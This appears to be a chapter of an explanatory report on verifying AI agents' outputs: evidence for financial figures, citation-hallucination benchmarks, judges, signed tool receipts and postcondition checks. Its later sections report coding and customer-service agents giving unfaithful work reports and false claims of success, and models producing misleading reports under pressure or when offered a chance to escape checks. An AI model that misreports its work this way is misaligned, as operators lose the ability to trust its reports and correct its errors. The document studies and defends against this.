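Few agent errors come from arithmetic, though. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 76.3%, a wrong definition, formula or interpretation for 16.8%, and arithmetic or sign errors for 1.1%. A language model did the sorting and nobody validated it, so the shares are rough, but the gap is very large. Re-running the agents' calculations would have caught almost none of these errors.

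The evidence for a single figure therefore has to be specific. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) requires the accounting concept, reporting period, unit and value for every number from a filing. For a derived number, it also requires a formula from a source other than the answer being tested. For example, Apple's total operating expenses for 2025 are research and development plus selling, general and administrative costs, or 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 million dollars. An agent that used the 2024 figures would get the wrong total even if it added them correctly.

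Each claim should also include the location of its evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) records each claim with an evidence type and a locator, such as the name of a stored field. A program compares exact values. Claims that need interpretation go to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage, and the system rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve. *Pramana* (2026) has agents declare the ground for a claim when they make it, which takes less work than reconstructing it later, though the declaration still needs checking.

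Missing evidence doesn't make a claim false. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) calls a claim "grounded" if tool outputs, retrieved text or calculations in the agent's trajectory support it. Outside sources confirmed 43% to 91% of the ungrounded claims, so it would have been wrong to treat them all as hallucinations. A checker therefore needs a third verdict, "not established", besides "accept" and "reject". Guo and colleagues never treat "not established" as "supported" by default.

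### When an opinion passes for an observation

*AgenticFinBench* does not count an agent's own reasoning or restatements as evidence. Many agent systems have no such rule for text that a tool returns. Suppose Northfield's analyst agent calls a tool named "dividend expert", which is another language model that replies that the dividend is safe. The scaffolding adds the reply to the analyst's input in the same form as a database record, and the report presents it as a finding.

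In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that this is a fault in how developers build agents, whatever the quality of the models. They divide tools into three classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reads the state of the outside world. A computation, such as sorting or filtering, transforms existing observations by a fixed rule. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements. Only the output of the first two can serve as an observation. The "dividend expert" is a generator that the scaffolding treats as an observer.

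A statement's warrant is the chain of accepted inferences that connects it to observations. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly warranted statement crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and is then treated as strongly warranted, although no step in between added an observation or a validated rule of inference.

Romanchuk and Bondar then argue that "self-licensing", in which generated statements help to certify themselves, is inevitable under three assumptions:

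1. The system treats agent outputs and tool outputs as interchangeable statements of one type.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the class of the tool.
3. It gives each statement a status (assert it, assert it conditionally or refuse), and model-generated statements can influence that status.

Suppose an agent writes a statement *p*₁, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns *p*₂. Under the second assumption, *p*₂ counts as an observation, and under the third, it can help determine the status of *p*₁. But *p*₂ is the same type of statement as *p*₁ and comes from the same kind of process, so the justification is circular, however good the second model is. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that using a language model as a judge is structurally unsound unless the system separates the classes.

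The argument is conceptual, reports no measurements, and applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. For those systems, it shows that a model's opinion is not an observation. A second model's opinion can still be evidence if that model approves true statements more often than false ones, but the assumptions don't settle whether it does. The second model may have read a filing that the first never opened, or it may repeat the first model's mistakes.

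Suppose 80 of a report's 100 claims are true, so the odds that a given claim is true are 4 to 1. A judge accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its approval multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.30 = 3, which makes them 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. If the judge also accepted 90% of false claims, the multiplier would be 1 and its approval would leave the odds unchanged. The only way to find out which case applies is to test the judge on claims with known answers. A second approval from the same model can't be counted as another factor of 3, because the model will tend to make errors on the same claims.

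Guan and colleagues' results give a rough idea of real multipliers. On one set of financial tasks, the share of accepted answers that were correct was 46.8% for a baseline called Direct, 56.4% for a judge, and 76.7% for FinVerify, which checks claims against filings and fixed rules. If Direct accepts everything, as its name suggests, acceptance by the judge multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.5, and acceptance by FinVerify multiplied them by about 3.7.

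Developers can therefore use a judge's approval if the system records it as an approval and not as a fact about Northfield. Under *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, a receiver should treat a statement as testimony if it rests only on the sender's word, and the judge's approval fits that category. A signed receipt for the tool call would prove what the tool returned, but not that the result was true.

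Which of the three classes a tool belongs to can depend on the claim. A web search, for example, is an observer only for claims about what a page contains. If the search tool returns a model's summary instead of the page, it is a generator even for those claims.

### Six claims from the Northfield report

The table applies all this to the running example, including the invented headcount and the unsupported sentence about Europe.

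| Claim | Kind | Evidence needed | Cheapest adequate check | If no evidence exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $460 million in 2025 | About the world | Audited accounts and any later correction | Read the income statement and search for a restatement | Write "Northfield reported" if the filing has the figure; otherwise cut it |
| The annual filing gives that figure | About a source | The filing itself | Open the cited page and match concept, year, unit and value | Remove the attribution |
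| Revenue rose 15% | Derived | Both years' revenue on the same basis | Match both inputs to the filings and recompute with a script | Cut the percentage |
| The agents checked all figures against the audited accounts | About the agents' own actions | The trajectory | Search it for the call that opened the accounts, then for a comparison of each figure | Do the check now or cut the sentence |
| Northfield employs about 1,200 people | About the world | A dated headcount from the company | Search the filing for the number of employees | Write "not stated in the filing" |
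| Demand in Europe drove the growth | About the world (a cause) | Sales by region, and evidence against other causes such as price rises | Compare regional sales, then have an analyst review the other explanations | Cut the cause, or attribute it to management if they gave it |

Several of these fallbacks replace a claim with a weaker one that the evidence supports, such as a claim about what Northfield reported instead of what it earned. For derived claims such as the 15%, a useful rule from *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) is that an intermediate claim takes the weakest status among the claims it depends on.

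The sentence about Europe needs the most evidence and is the easiest to approve too soon. Regional figures might show that European sales grew fastest, but they would not show that demand caused the growth. *ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates medical studies, blocks causal wording when the evidence is only descriptive.

The developer has to allow the fallback for the headcount before the agents run, by letting the investors' template accept either a number or "not stated in the filing". *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that writes research papers, lets its writer mark a claim "unsourced" and then automatically drops that claim.

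## Checking factual claims against sources

Checking a claim about Northfield's revenue or headcount against a source takes five steps: fetch the source, confirm that it is the one cited, find the relevant passage, test whether the passage supports the claim, and decide whether the source is reliable. A claim can pass one step and fail the next. Tests of models from late 2025 suggest that models with web search cite real sources that don't support the claim more often than they invent sources.

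### Fetching the source and confirming that it exists

If the Northfield report cites "Northfield Pumps, Annual Report 2025, p. 62", the checker needs the full text of that filing. A search engine returns only snippets, usually a sentence or two around the search words, and the figure may be in a table or footnote that no snippet shows. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) criticises SAFE, the 2024 search-based checker, for relying on snippets. SAFE can reject a true claim because its search never returned the supporting passage, or accept a false one because a snippet was ambiguous.

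A failed fetch usually returns an error message, a login page or a suspiciously short text. The verdict on the claim should then be "not established". Fan and colleagues' checker records technical failures separately, so a blocked page doesn't count as a hallucination.

Once the document is open, the checker has to compare it with the citation. For a court case such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), Fan and colleagues' checker looks at the names of the parties, the volume, the page and the year. If any detail is wrong, the citation fails, and the checker may not quietly correct it. When a source is invented, either no record matches the citation or its details lead to a different document. A program that only tests whether a link opens will miss the second case.

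This strict rule suits a benchmark, where every system has to meet the same standard. In a working pipeline, when a claim gives the wrong year for a real filing, the checker should record a correction instead of deleting the claim.

The checker shouldn't decide whether a source exists by how believable it sounds. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI news filter at the company Workloft picked out Anthropic's announcement of a standard for letting AI agents operate laboratory equipment. The summary included a claim that an agent had cut the time to re-lock a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6. The next stage of review flagged the item as a probable invention, partly because the laser detail seemed so odd. Opening Anthropic's page showed that the announcement was real. This is a single anecdote from a small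 company, but any model is likely to classify an event as implausible if it happened after the model's training ended. Rejecting claims because they seem implausible would therefore produce the most false alarms on the newest facts.

### Finding the passage and testing what it supports

A long document often contains several passages that resemble the right one. Northfield's filing might give the headcount of its largest factory but not of the whole company, and a model searching for "number of employees" may return the factory's figure. The error is hard to spot afterwards because the number does appear in the filing.

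*Calling the AI bluff*, a small September 2026 test by Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI agents, measured this kind of error. Models and paid services had to extract a detail from web pages that lacked it but contained a decoy, such as an old price in place of the current one. Sixteen models filled in the missing field 70.7% of the time. The rate fell to 20.2% when the instructions also told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess. With that instruction, the best two models each made one such error in about 36 pages, while Firecrawl, a paid extraction service, made 24 in 36. Each system had only one run, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the added instruction had a large effect. An agent that gets its "source text" from such a tool may be checking claims against values that the tool made up. Asking for the exact passage along with the value helps, because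 a program can then search the original page for those words.

After finding the right passage, the checker must decide whether it supports the whole claim. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists and the citation was correct, but the paper's criteria require that the answers not change over time. A reader who knew only the paper's title would probably have accepted the claim.

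Many unsupported claims start from something true in the source and strengthen it. The Northfield report could do this in several ways:

| Passage in the filing | Claim in the report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in Europe rose 9% | Demand in Europe drove the company's growth | A regional figure became a cause |
| We expect to open a second plant in 2027 | Northfield will open a second plant in 2027 | An expectation became a certainty |
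| The new pump used up to 20% less energy in laboratory tests | The new pump uses 20% less energy | The best laboratory result became the normal one |
| Repair revenue fell 3% in the fourth quarter | Repair revenue fell 3% in 2025 | A quarter became a year |

In each row the claim shares most of its words with the passage, so a checker that measures similarity would probably approve all four. Fan and colleagues' checker counts partial support as no support. A pipeline can instead use the weaker claim, such as "the company expects to open a second plant".

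### Deciding whether the source deserves belief

A source can fully support a claim and still be wrong, as the Northfield filing was when it counted orders the company never shipped. The checker has to ask how the author could have known the fact, whether a more direct source exists, and whether anyone has since corrected it. For Northfield's headcount, the company's own filing is better evidence than a business directory, which may have copied an old figure.

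The source may also be AI-generated text. In 2025, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, published a paper on the benefits of AI. Moon (2026) reported in the Engadget article *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* that an investigation had found the paper full of AI hallucinations. Either nobody checked the paper's claims against their sources before KPMG published it, or the check missed the errors.

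A research agent that found the paper before the investigation could have fetched it, confirmed that KPMG published it, found a relevant passage and repeated the passage accurately. If that passage was one of the hallucinations, the agent's claim would have passed every check except whether the passage was true. A checker that gave extra weight to well-known publishers would have been more likely to approve the claim.

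Tracing a claim back to the survey, measurement or filing that first established it is more useful than running a program that detects machine writing, since generated text can be true. A claim is suspect when its source's own references can't be traced, or when a precise figure has no stated origin. Five websites that give the same figure in nearly the same words may have all copied it from one page. If so, they are one piece of evidence, and a checker that counts them as five will be far too confident.

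### How automated support checking works

Automated checkers mostly handle the middle of this procedure. A retrieval program finds documents and picks out the passages most relevant to the claim, and a second program decides whether those passages support it. The second program can be a language model used as a judge, or an entailment model, which is trained to label whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

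Fan and colleagues' judge is GPT-5-mini, and their system works as follows:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. For each claim, a model writes search queries and decides after each round whether it has enough evidence. It can search up to five times, with five results per round, and typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF each time.
3. The system cuts the documents into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. It finds them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
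4. The judge gives one verdict on the reference and another on the content. If it cannot decide, a model that can search the web itself takes over.

To test this system, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The system matched the students' final labels for whether the content had support on 87.9% of claims, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other on 92.5%, so some of these cases are hard for people too. Checking whether the reference was real was easier, and the system matched the students on 97.0% of claims.

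The three-point lead over OpenAI's model is only about four claims and could be chance. The difference in cost is clearer, since Fan and colleagues' system took about as long but cost a third as much. But about one content verdict in eight still differed from the students', which is a lot if no person checks the results.

Some claims can only be checked by combining several passages. "Northfield owns a company based in Lyon" might rest on one document about an acquisition and another giving the acquired firm's address. A checker that looks for a single supporting passage may find none, or may accept one about some other company in Lyon. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) presents a system designed for this kind of reasoning, different from the 2024 checker of the same name. It breaks an argument into triples, such as (Northfield, acquired, Delta Valves) and (Delta Valves, is based in, Lyon).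 A separate model checks each triple against the supplied passages before the model producing the argument may continue. If a triple has no support, the checking model returns an explanation of the error and a suggested fix.

On 3,000 questions from three standard sets, this raised the accuracy of the final answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the best alternative Kwon and colleagues ran. When the first model checked its own steps instead, average accuracy fell slightly, from 76.7% without checking to 75.2%. The main tests used fairly small models, and every question came with ten passages that included the right ones, so the gain comes from checking support when retrieval has already succeeded. Kwon and colleagues had also removed questions for which their software found no complete chain of evidence (between 3% and 14% of each validation set), which an agent on the open web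 can't do.

### What HalluHard found

Fan and colleagues built their checker for HalluHard, a benchmark that measures how often models' cited claims fail. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The instructions require a citation for each factual claim, except in programming.

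To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited domains and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per domain for each model. They counted a claim as a hallucination if its reference failed or its content lacked support. For programming, they judged whole answers and looked for software packages, imports and functions that don't exist.

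The table gives the hallucination rates of the two systems tested both with and without web search at the same reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 had its reasoning mode on.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
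| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. The benchmark's website, *HalluHard*, also lists roughly 30% for GPT-5.2 with search, but the detailed results put it at 38.2%. But search made little difference to GPT-5.2 on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with it.

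For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how many claims failed because of the reference and how many because of the content. A claim can fail on both, so the last column here subtracts the reference failures from the overall failure rate. This gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but are not supported by it.

| System | Reference failed | Content unsupported | Sound reference, unsupported content |
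|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

With search, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both cited real sources more than 90% of the time. But search barely changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. Such claims make up about three-quarters of Opus 4.5's remaining hallucinations and nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5.2's. A program that only confirms that citations are real would miss all of them. For GPT-5.2, it would report an error rate of about 6%, while the full check finds more than 50%.

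Part of the reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from their search results. They could find a paper's title and perhaps its abstract, but had to guess the details. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, and research papers less often. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore be partly due to easier sources. A developer can fix at least the access problem by giving the agent a tool that reads whole PDFs.

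These rates are rough. If every disagreement between the checker and the students had gone in the same direction, a measured content failure rate of 30% could be off by about 12 points. "Reference failed" also covers real sources with a wrong detail in the citation, so the share of sources that don't exist is lower than the rate in the table. The questions are also deliberately difficult. In a side experiment with short questions, models were more likely to decline to answer when a paper or artwork was fictitious than when it was real but obscure, because obscure facts appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess.

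The models are also about a year old, all released between August and December 2025. Performance with search was improving quickly then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the error rate on the search part of its FACTS benchmark fell by 55% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Current models may well do better on HalluHard. Fan and colleagues also did not test deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. More searching makes such an agent more likely to find the right passage, but a longer report also contains more claims that can go beyond their sources.

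In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. A model takes the whole conversation as input for each answer, and Fan and colleagues argue that it builds on its own earlier mistakes. To test this, they counted how many wrong references from a model's first answers to research questions reappeared later. Without search or reasoning, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, or 20%. With reasoning it repeated 19 of 152, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

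Some errors clearly carry over into later answers, but most of the wrong references never reappeared, so copying can't explain every later error. The follow-up questions may also be about finer details, which are harder to get right. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn, apparently because the conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function. Still, a developer can stop the copying by checking each answer's references before adding the answer to the conversation history.

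## Checking what agents say they did

An agent's claims about its own actions, such as "We checked all figures against the audited accounts" in the Northfield report, need a separate check. This is in one respect easier than checking claims about the outside world, because the operator (the person or company that runs the agents) also runs the software that carries out their actions, and can make that software record everything.

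The operator needs both the trajectory and the state of the system after the agent has finished, which includes files, database entries and sent emails. A claim such as "I opened the accounts" can be checked against the trajectory, and a claim such as "I issued the refund" against the state of the system. The agent's closing report can't replace either record, because it is predicted text like the rest of the agent's output.

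Some work leaves no trace in either record. If Northfield's reviewer agent opened the accounts but compared the figures only while writing its reply, the trajectory shows that it opened the accounts but not that it compared the figures. A developer can make the comparison checkable by having a script do it, because the script's inputs and result then appear in the trajectory.

### Unfaithful reports by coding agents

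Developers now often give a coding agent a long task, leave it to edit files and run commands, and read only its report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable these reports are. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents, and compared each with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted those records or went beyond what the records established.

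Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The conversations come from public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions, so the rate inside companies may differ.

Yang and colleagues categorized the errors using a separate set of 339 claims, each of which an agent had admitted was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it.

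| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

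The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories. They cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so errors that are hard to notice may be more common than the table suggests.

One of the misreported observations involved a linter, a program that looks for errors and bad formatting in code. The agent filtered out everything the linter printed except one line, which gave the number of files it had gone through (236) and stated that it had made no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean." But that line shows only that the linter ran and changed nothing, and it can appear alongside error messages. A later check found a formatting error. A checker that confirmed only that the linter had run would have approved the report.

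In another case, a user's program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code discarded every block of instructions it was supposed to run, because each block began with a comment.

Both agents had done real work but were wrong about what it had achieved. A passing test or a finished edit is therefore weak evidence of success unless it covers the version and conditions in the claim. Errors like these also take more time to fix when they are discovered late. After a challenge, dealing with one took a median of three further user messages.

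Claims of completion deserve the most attention. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with the records. The records contradicted claims of completion in nine reports, but contradicted none of the reports in which the agent admitted partial failure. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an extended version of an existing agent, the delivered agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted.

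### False success

In customer service, an agent's false report can go straight to the customer. An airline's agent might write that a $686 refund has gone to the customer's card when the database contains no such refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it did not.

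Advani's main data are 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of the system with the correct one, so an agent can't pass just by claiming success. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, failed 1,730 of these runs. In 616 of the failures the agent claimed success, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. An operator who reads only the agents' messages has to tell these runs from the true successes. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false.

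False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the system's state without relying on the agent. This may be why false success was so rare, since a customer whose phone still doesn't work can say so before the agent closes the case. But the evidence is one set of tasks with 15 false successes, and those tasks may differ from the others in other ways.

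The rates also depend on Advani's method for identifying claims of success, which was to search each agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been". A person who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The review left out the fifth of failures whose wording was ambiguous, so the true number of false successes could be somewhat higher.

A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this problem. Its agents work in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and some write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%. This figure doesn't represent agents in general, because the models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani used only two of the four agent designs. The other two wrote "success" every time they finished, so their entries couldn't help distinguish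 successful runs from failed ones.

### Why judges failed in one study and worked in another

An operator with thousands of trajectories needs software to find the false reports. Advani first tried language models as judges, giving five of them a set of trajectories and asking whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured their performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

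No judge scored above 0.640 with any of the prompts Advani tried, which included a checklist, a step-by-step review and one without the agent's final message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score without the final message. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which even the agent hadn't seen. The judges seem to have relied on the agents' wording. They rated runs with confident closing language as much more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome.

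Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained text classifiers, which count words and pairs of words and learn which ones are typical of false success. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, a classifier scored 0.83. On AppWorld, where the input was the agent's sequence of calls, a classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. Unlike the tau2-bench test, the AppWorld test contained no successful runs, so the classifier only had to tell false successes from failures that the agent had admitted. A typical false success there consisted of many calls that read data and none that changed anything.

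These classifiers predict failure from patterns in past runs, without checking facts such as whether a particular refund exists. Their predictions depend on the vocabulary of the training data. A classifier trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, scored about 0.7 at best. When the tau2-bench classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms.

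Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same 10% flag rate, but this figure exaggerates the gap between the judge and the classifier. Nearly half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test, based on the classifier's published rates. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could therefore have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so comparing the classifier's 0.83 with the judge's 0.64 is fairer.

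Yang and colleagues got much better results from a language model. Their FaithDetector gives GPT-6 Astra the complete report and the trajectory that led to it. Using the four categories of error as a guide, the model picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the records and gives a verdict on each, with the evidence. They also gave the same model the same records with only the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on 2,356 claims. Macro-F1, as before, gives equal weight to the two kinds of claim, here faithful and unfaithful.

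| | FaithDetector | One-line question |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Share of unfaithful claims that it flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of its flags that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but its code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this mismatch, which the one-line question missed. It also raised some unnecessary alarms. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, even though that installation normally creates it.

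The records probably explain part of the difference between FaithDetector and Advani's judges. Yang and colleagues' annotators labelled claims using the same records that FaithDetector reads, and left out claims that these records couldn't settle, so the answer was always somewhere in the input. In Advani's study, the answer was in the final state of a database, which the judges never saw. On AppWorld, the judges saw only the list of calls, without their results.

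The questions also differed in precision. A judge has to find only one passage of code to decide whether a list has infinite scroll, while deciding whether an agent completed a customer's task requires working out what the company's rules allow, what the database should contain at the end, and whether the agent's calls would produce that. FaithDetector beat the one-line question by nearly 13 points with the same model and records, which suggests that specific questions help.

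Advani's judges are also older models, dating from 2024 and 2025, while GPT-6 Astra dates from 2026. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, and AUROC and macro-F1 are not comparable, so these results don't show how much each factor contributed. Running GPT-6 Astra on Advani's trajectories would help separate their effects.

A joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea fits the first two explanations. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave their judge the full trajectory and 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. In one run, an agent sent a new employee a welcome email that mentioned an attached handbook. The judge found no attachment in the tool call and marked the criterion as failed. Baek and colleagues found that the judge could generally identify such false claims of completion, though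 they don't give a rate.

### Signed tool receipts

A checker can rely on a trajectory only if the agent can't add to it or change it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that makes tool records hard to forge. Suppose a user asks whether Alice has sent any emails about a deadline. The system then works in six steps:

1. The model asks for an email search. The runtime, which is the part of the scaffolding that executes tools, runs the search outside the model.
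2. The runtime writes a receipt. This contains an ID, the name of the tool, the time, the number of results (three, say), key facts such as the senders' names, and a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code.
3. The runtime signs the receipt by computing another code from its fields and a secret key. The model never receives the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a search that didn't happen.
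4. The model receives the search results and the receipt's ID. It writes its answer and labels each claim with the receipt it relies on and the kind of support, such as a direct result, an inference or an absence of results.
5. A verification program looks up each receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. "Alice sent five emails" fails because the receipt records three, and "I found no emails" fails for the same reason. For an inference such as "Alice seems worried", the program can only confirm that the emails behind it exist.
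6. The user sees the answer with a trust level for each claim or paragraph.

Basu's printed formula for the signature covers the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts, although the text describes the count as protected. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change a count of three emails to five, and the signature would still be valid. A developer who copies the design should sign every field.

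Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. Two-thirds contained one of six kinds of injected error, in equal numbers.

| Injected error | Detected |
|---|---|
| The answer refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| The answer says that nothing was found, but the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| The answer gets a fact from the tool's output wrong | 89.1% |
| The answer gives the wrong number of results | 87.6% |
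| The answer presents an inference as a direct result | 82.3% |
| The answer cites a web page that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates average 87%. The false alarm rate was 4%, and the check added about 12 milliseconds to each answer. An injected error, such as a "3" changed to a "5", is probably easier to catch than a misleading paraphrase, so the detection rate could well be lower for real errors.

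A test on live output suggests that false alarms are a larger problem than missed detections. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that runs separately from the agent, signs a receipt for each tool call and compares the receipts with the agent's ordinary prose. The receipts distinguish calls that succeeded from calls that failed, crashed or never ran, and only a successful call can support a claim of success. In 60 live runs, the program caught 25 of the 26 unsupported answers, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones (38%). Six of these false alarms involved tools whose names the program didn't recognise. In the other seven, the agent had correctly reported that something it tried had failed, and the program misread the sentence. An operator who rejected flagged answers would often reject honest reports of failure.

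A valid receipt can still record a false result. If the email server misses a message, the receipt has a valid signature but the wrong number. Basu and Maxwell both acknowledge that their systems don't catch this.

A tool can also report success without having acted. Many command-line programs ask for confirmation before they act, but an agent's scaffolding often gives them no way to receive an answer. Some then skip the action and still return the code 0, which conventionally means success. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 156 commands that ask for confirmation, and 18 of them did this. One was a clean-up command that removed nothing, yet a signed receipt for it would accurately record a 0.

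The same researchers built a tool called Receipt, which doesn't sign anything but alerts the agent when a program is waiting for an answer. They tried it with five models on tasks that contained a hidden question of this kind. False successes fell from 34 in 225 runs without the tool to 9 in 225 with it. A text classifier modelled on Advani's found only 6 of the original 34 when it flagged a tenth of the runs. Many of these false reports evidently began with missing information, and supplying it prevented more of them than the classifier found.

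Better information doesn't prevent all misleading reports, though. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks in which they had to report what their tools had returned, including some explicit error messages. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs with a misleading report ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.75% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the instructions added pressure, a reward, a conflicting goal or an opportunity to escape checks, the range was 27% to 81%. Xu and colleagues call this deception. Whether or not that is the right word, some of the reports misrepresented information that the models had in their input.

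### Checking the resulting state

The most direct check is to look at the result itself instead of relying on the agent's report or the tool's reply. Suppose Northfield also has a customer-service agent, which writes, "Your refund of $240 for order 5518 has gone through." A separate program with read-only access to the payments database can look up order 5518 to check whether the refund was made.

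The program has to check more than whether a refund exists. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses the term "postcondition" for a test that is true only if an action had all its intended effects. The paper's postcondition for creating an invoice is that the entry exists with the right invoice number and amount. A half-finished entry would pass a check for existence alone. For Northfield's refund, the postcondition should include the order, the customer, the amount and a status of "completed".

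The program should also look for changes that nobody asked for. An agent could correctly refund order 5518 but also refund it a second time or cancel a different order. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test with 507 business cases, compares the whole final database with the expected one, which exposes duplicate entries and refunds on the wrong order. *LoWAgent* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, checks for unintended changes when a task implies that nothing else should change.

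The check can miss a refund that was issued, because some systems take a while to show a new entry. If the program finds no refund, it should report "not established" until it has waited and looked again. An agent that treats the first empty result as a failure may issue the refund twice.

Someone who knows the business has to write the postconditions, since software can't work out from a call to a refund tool what a correct refund involves. The agent shouldn't write them during the task, or it could define success as whatever it happened to do. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a system in which the operator's side lists the required answers in advance, and the agent may declare the task complete only if every answer passes a check against the receipts. Such a list also exposes omissions. If a customer asked for two refunds and the agent issued and reported only one, every claim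 in its report would be true, but the check would find no receipt for the second refund.

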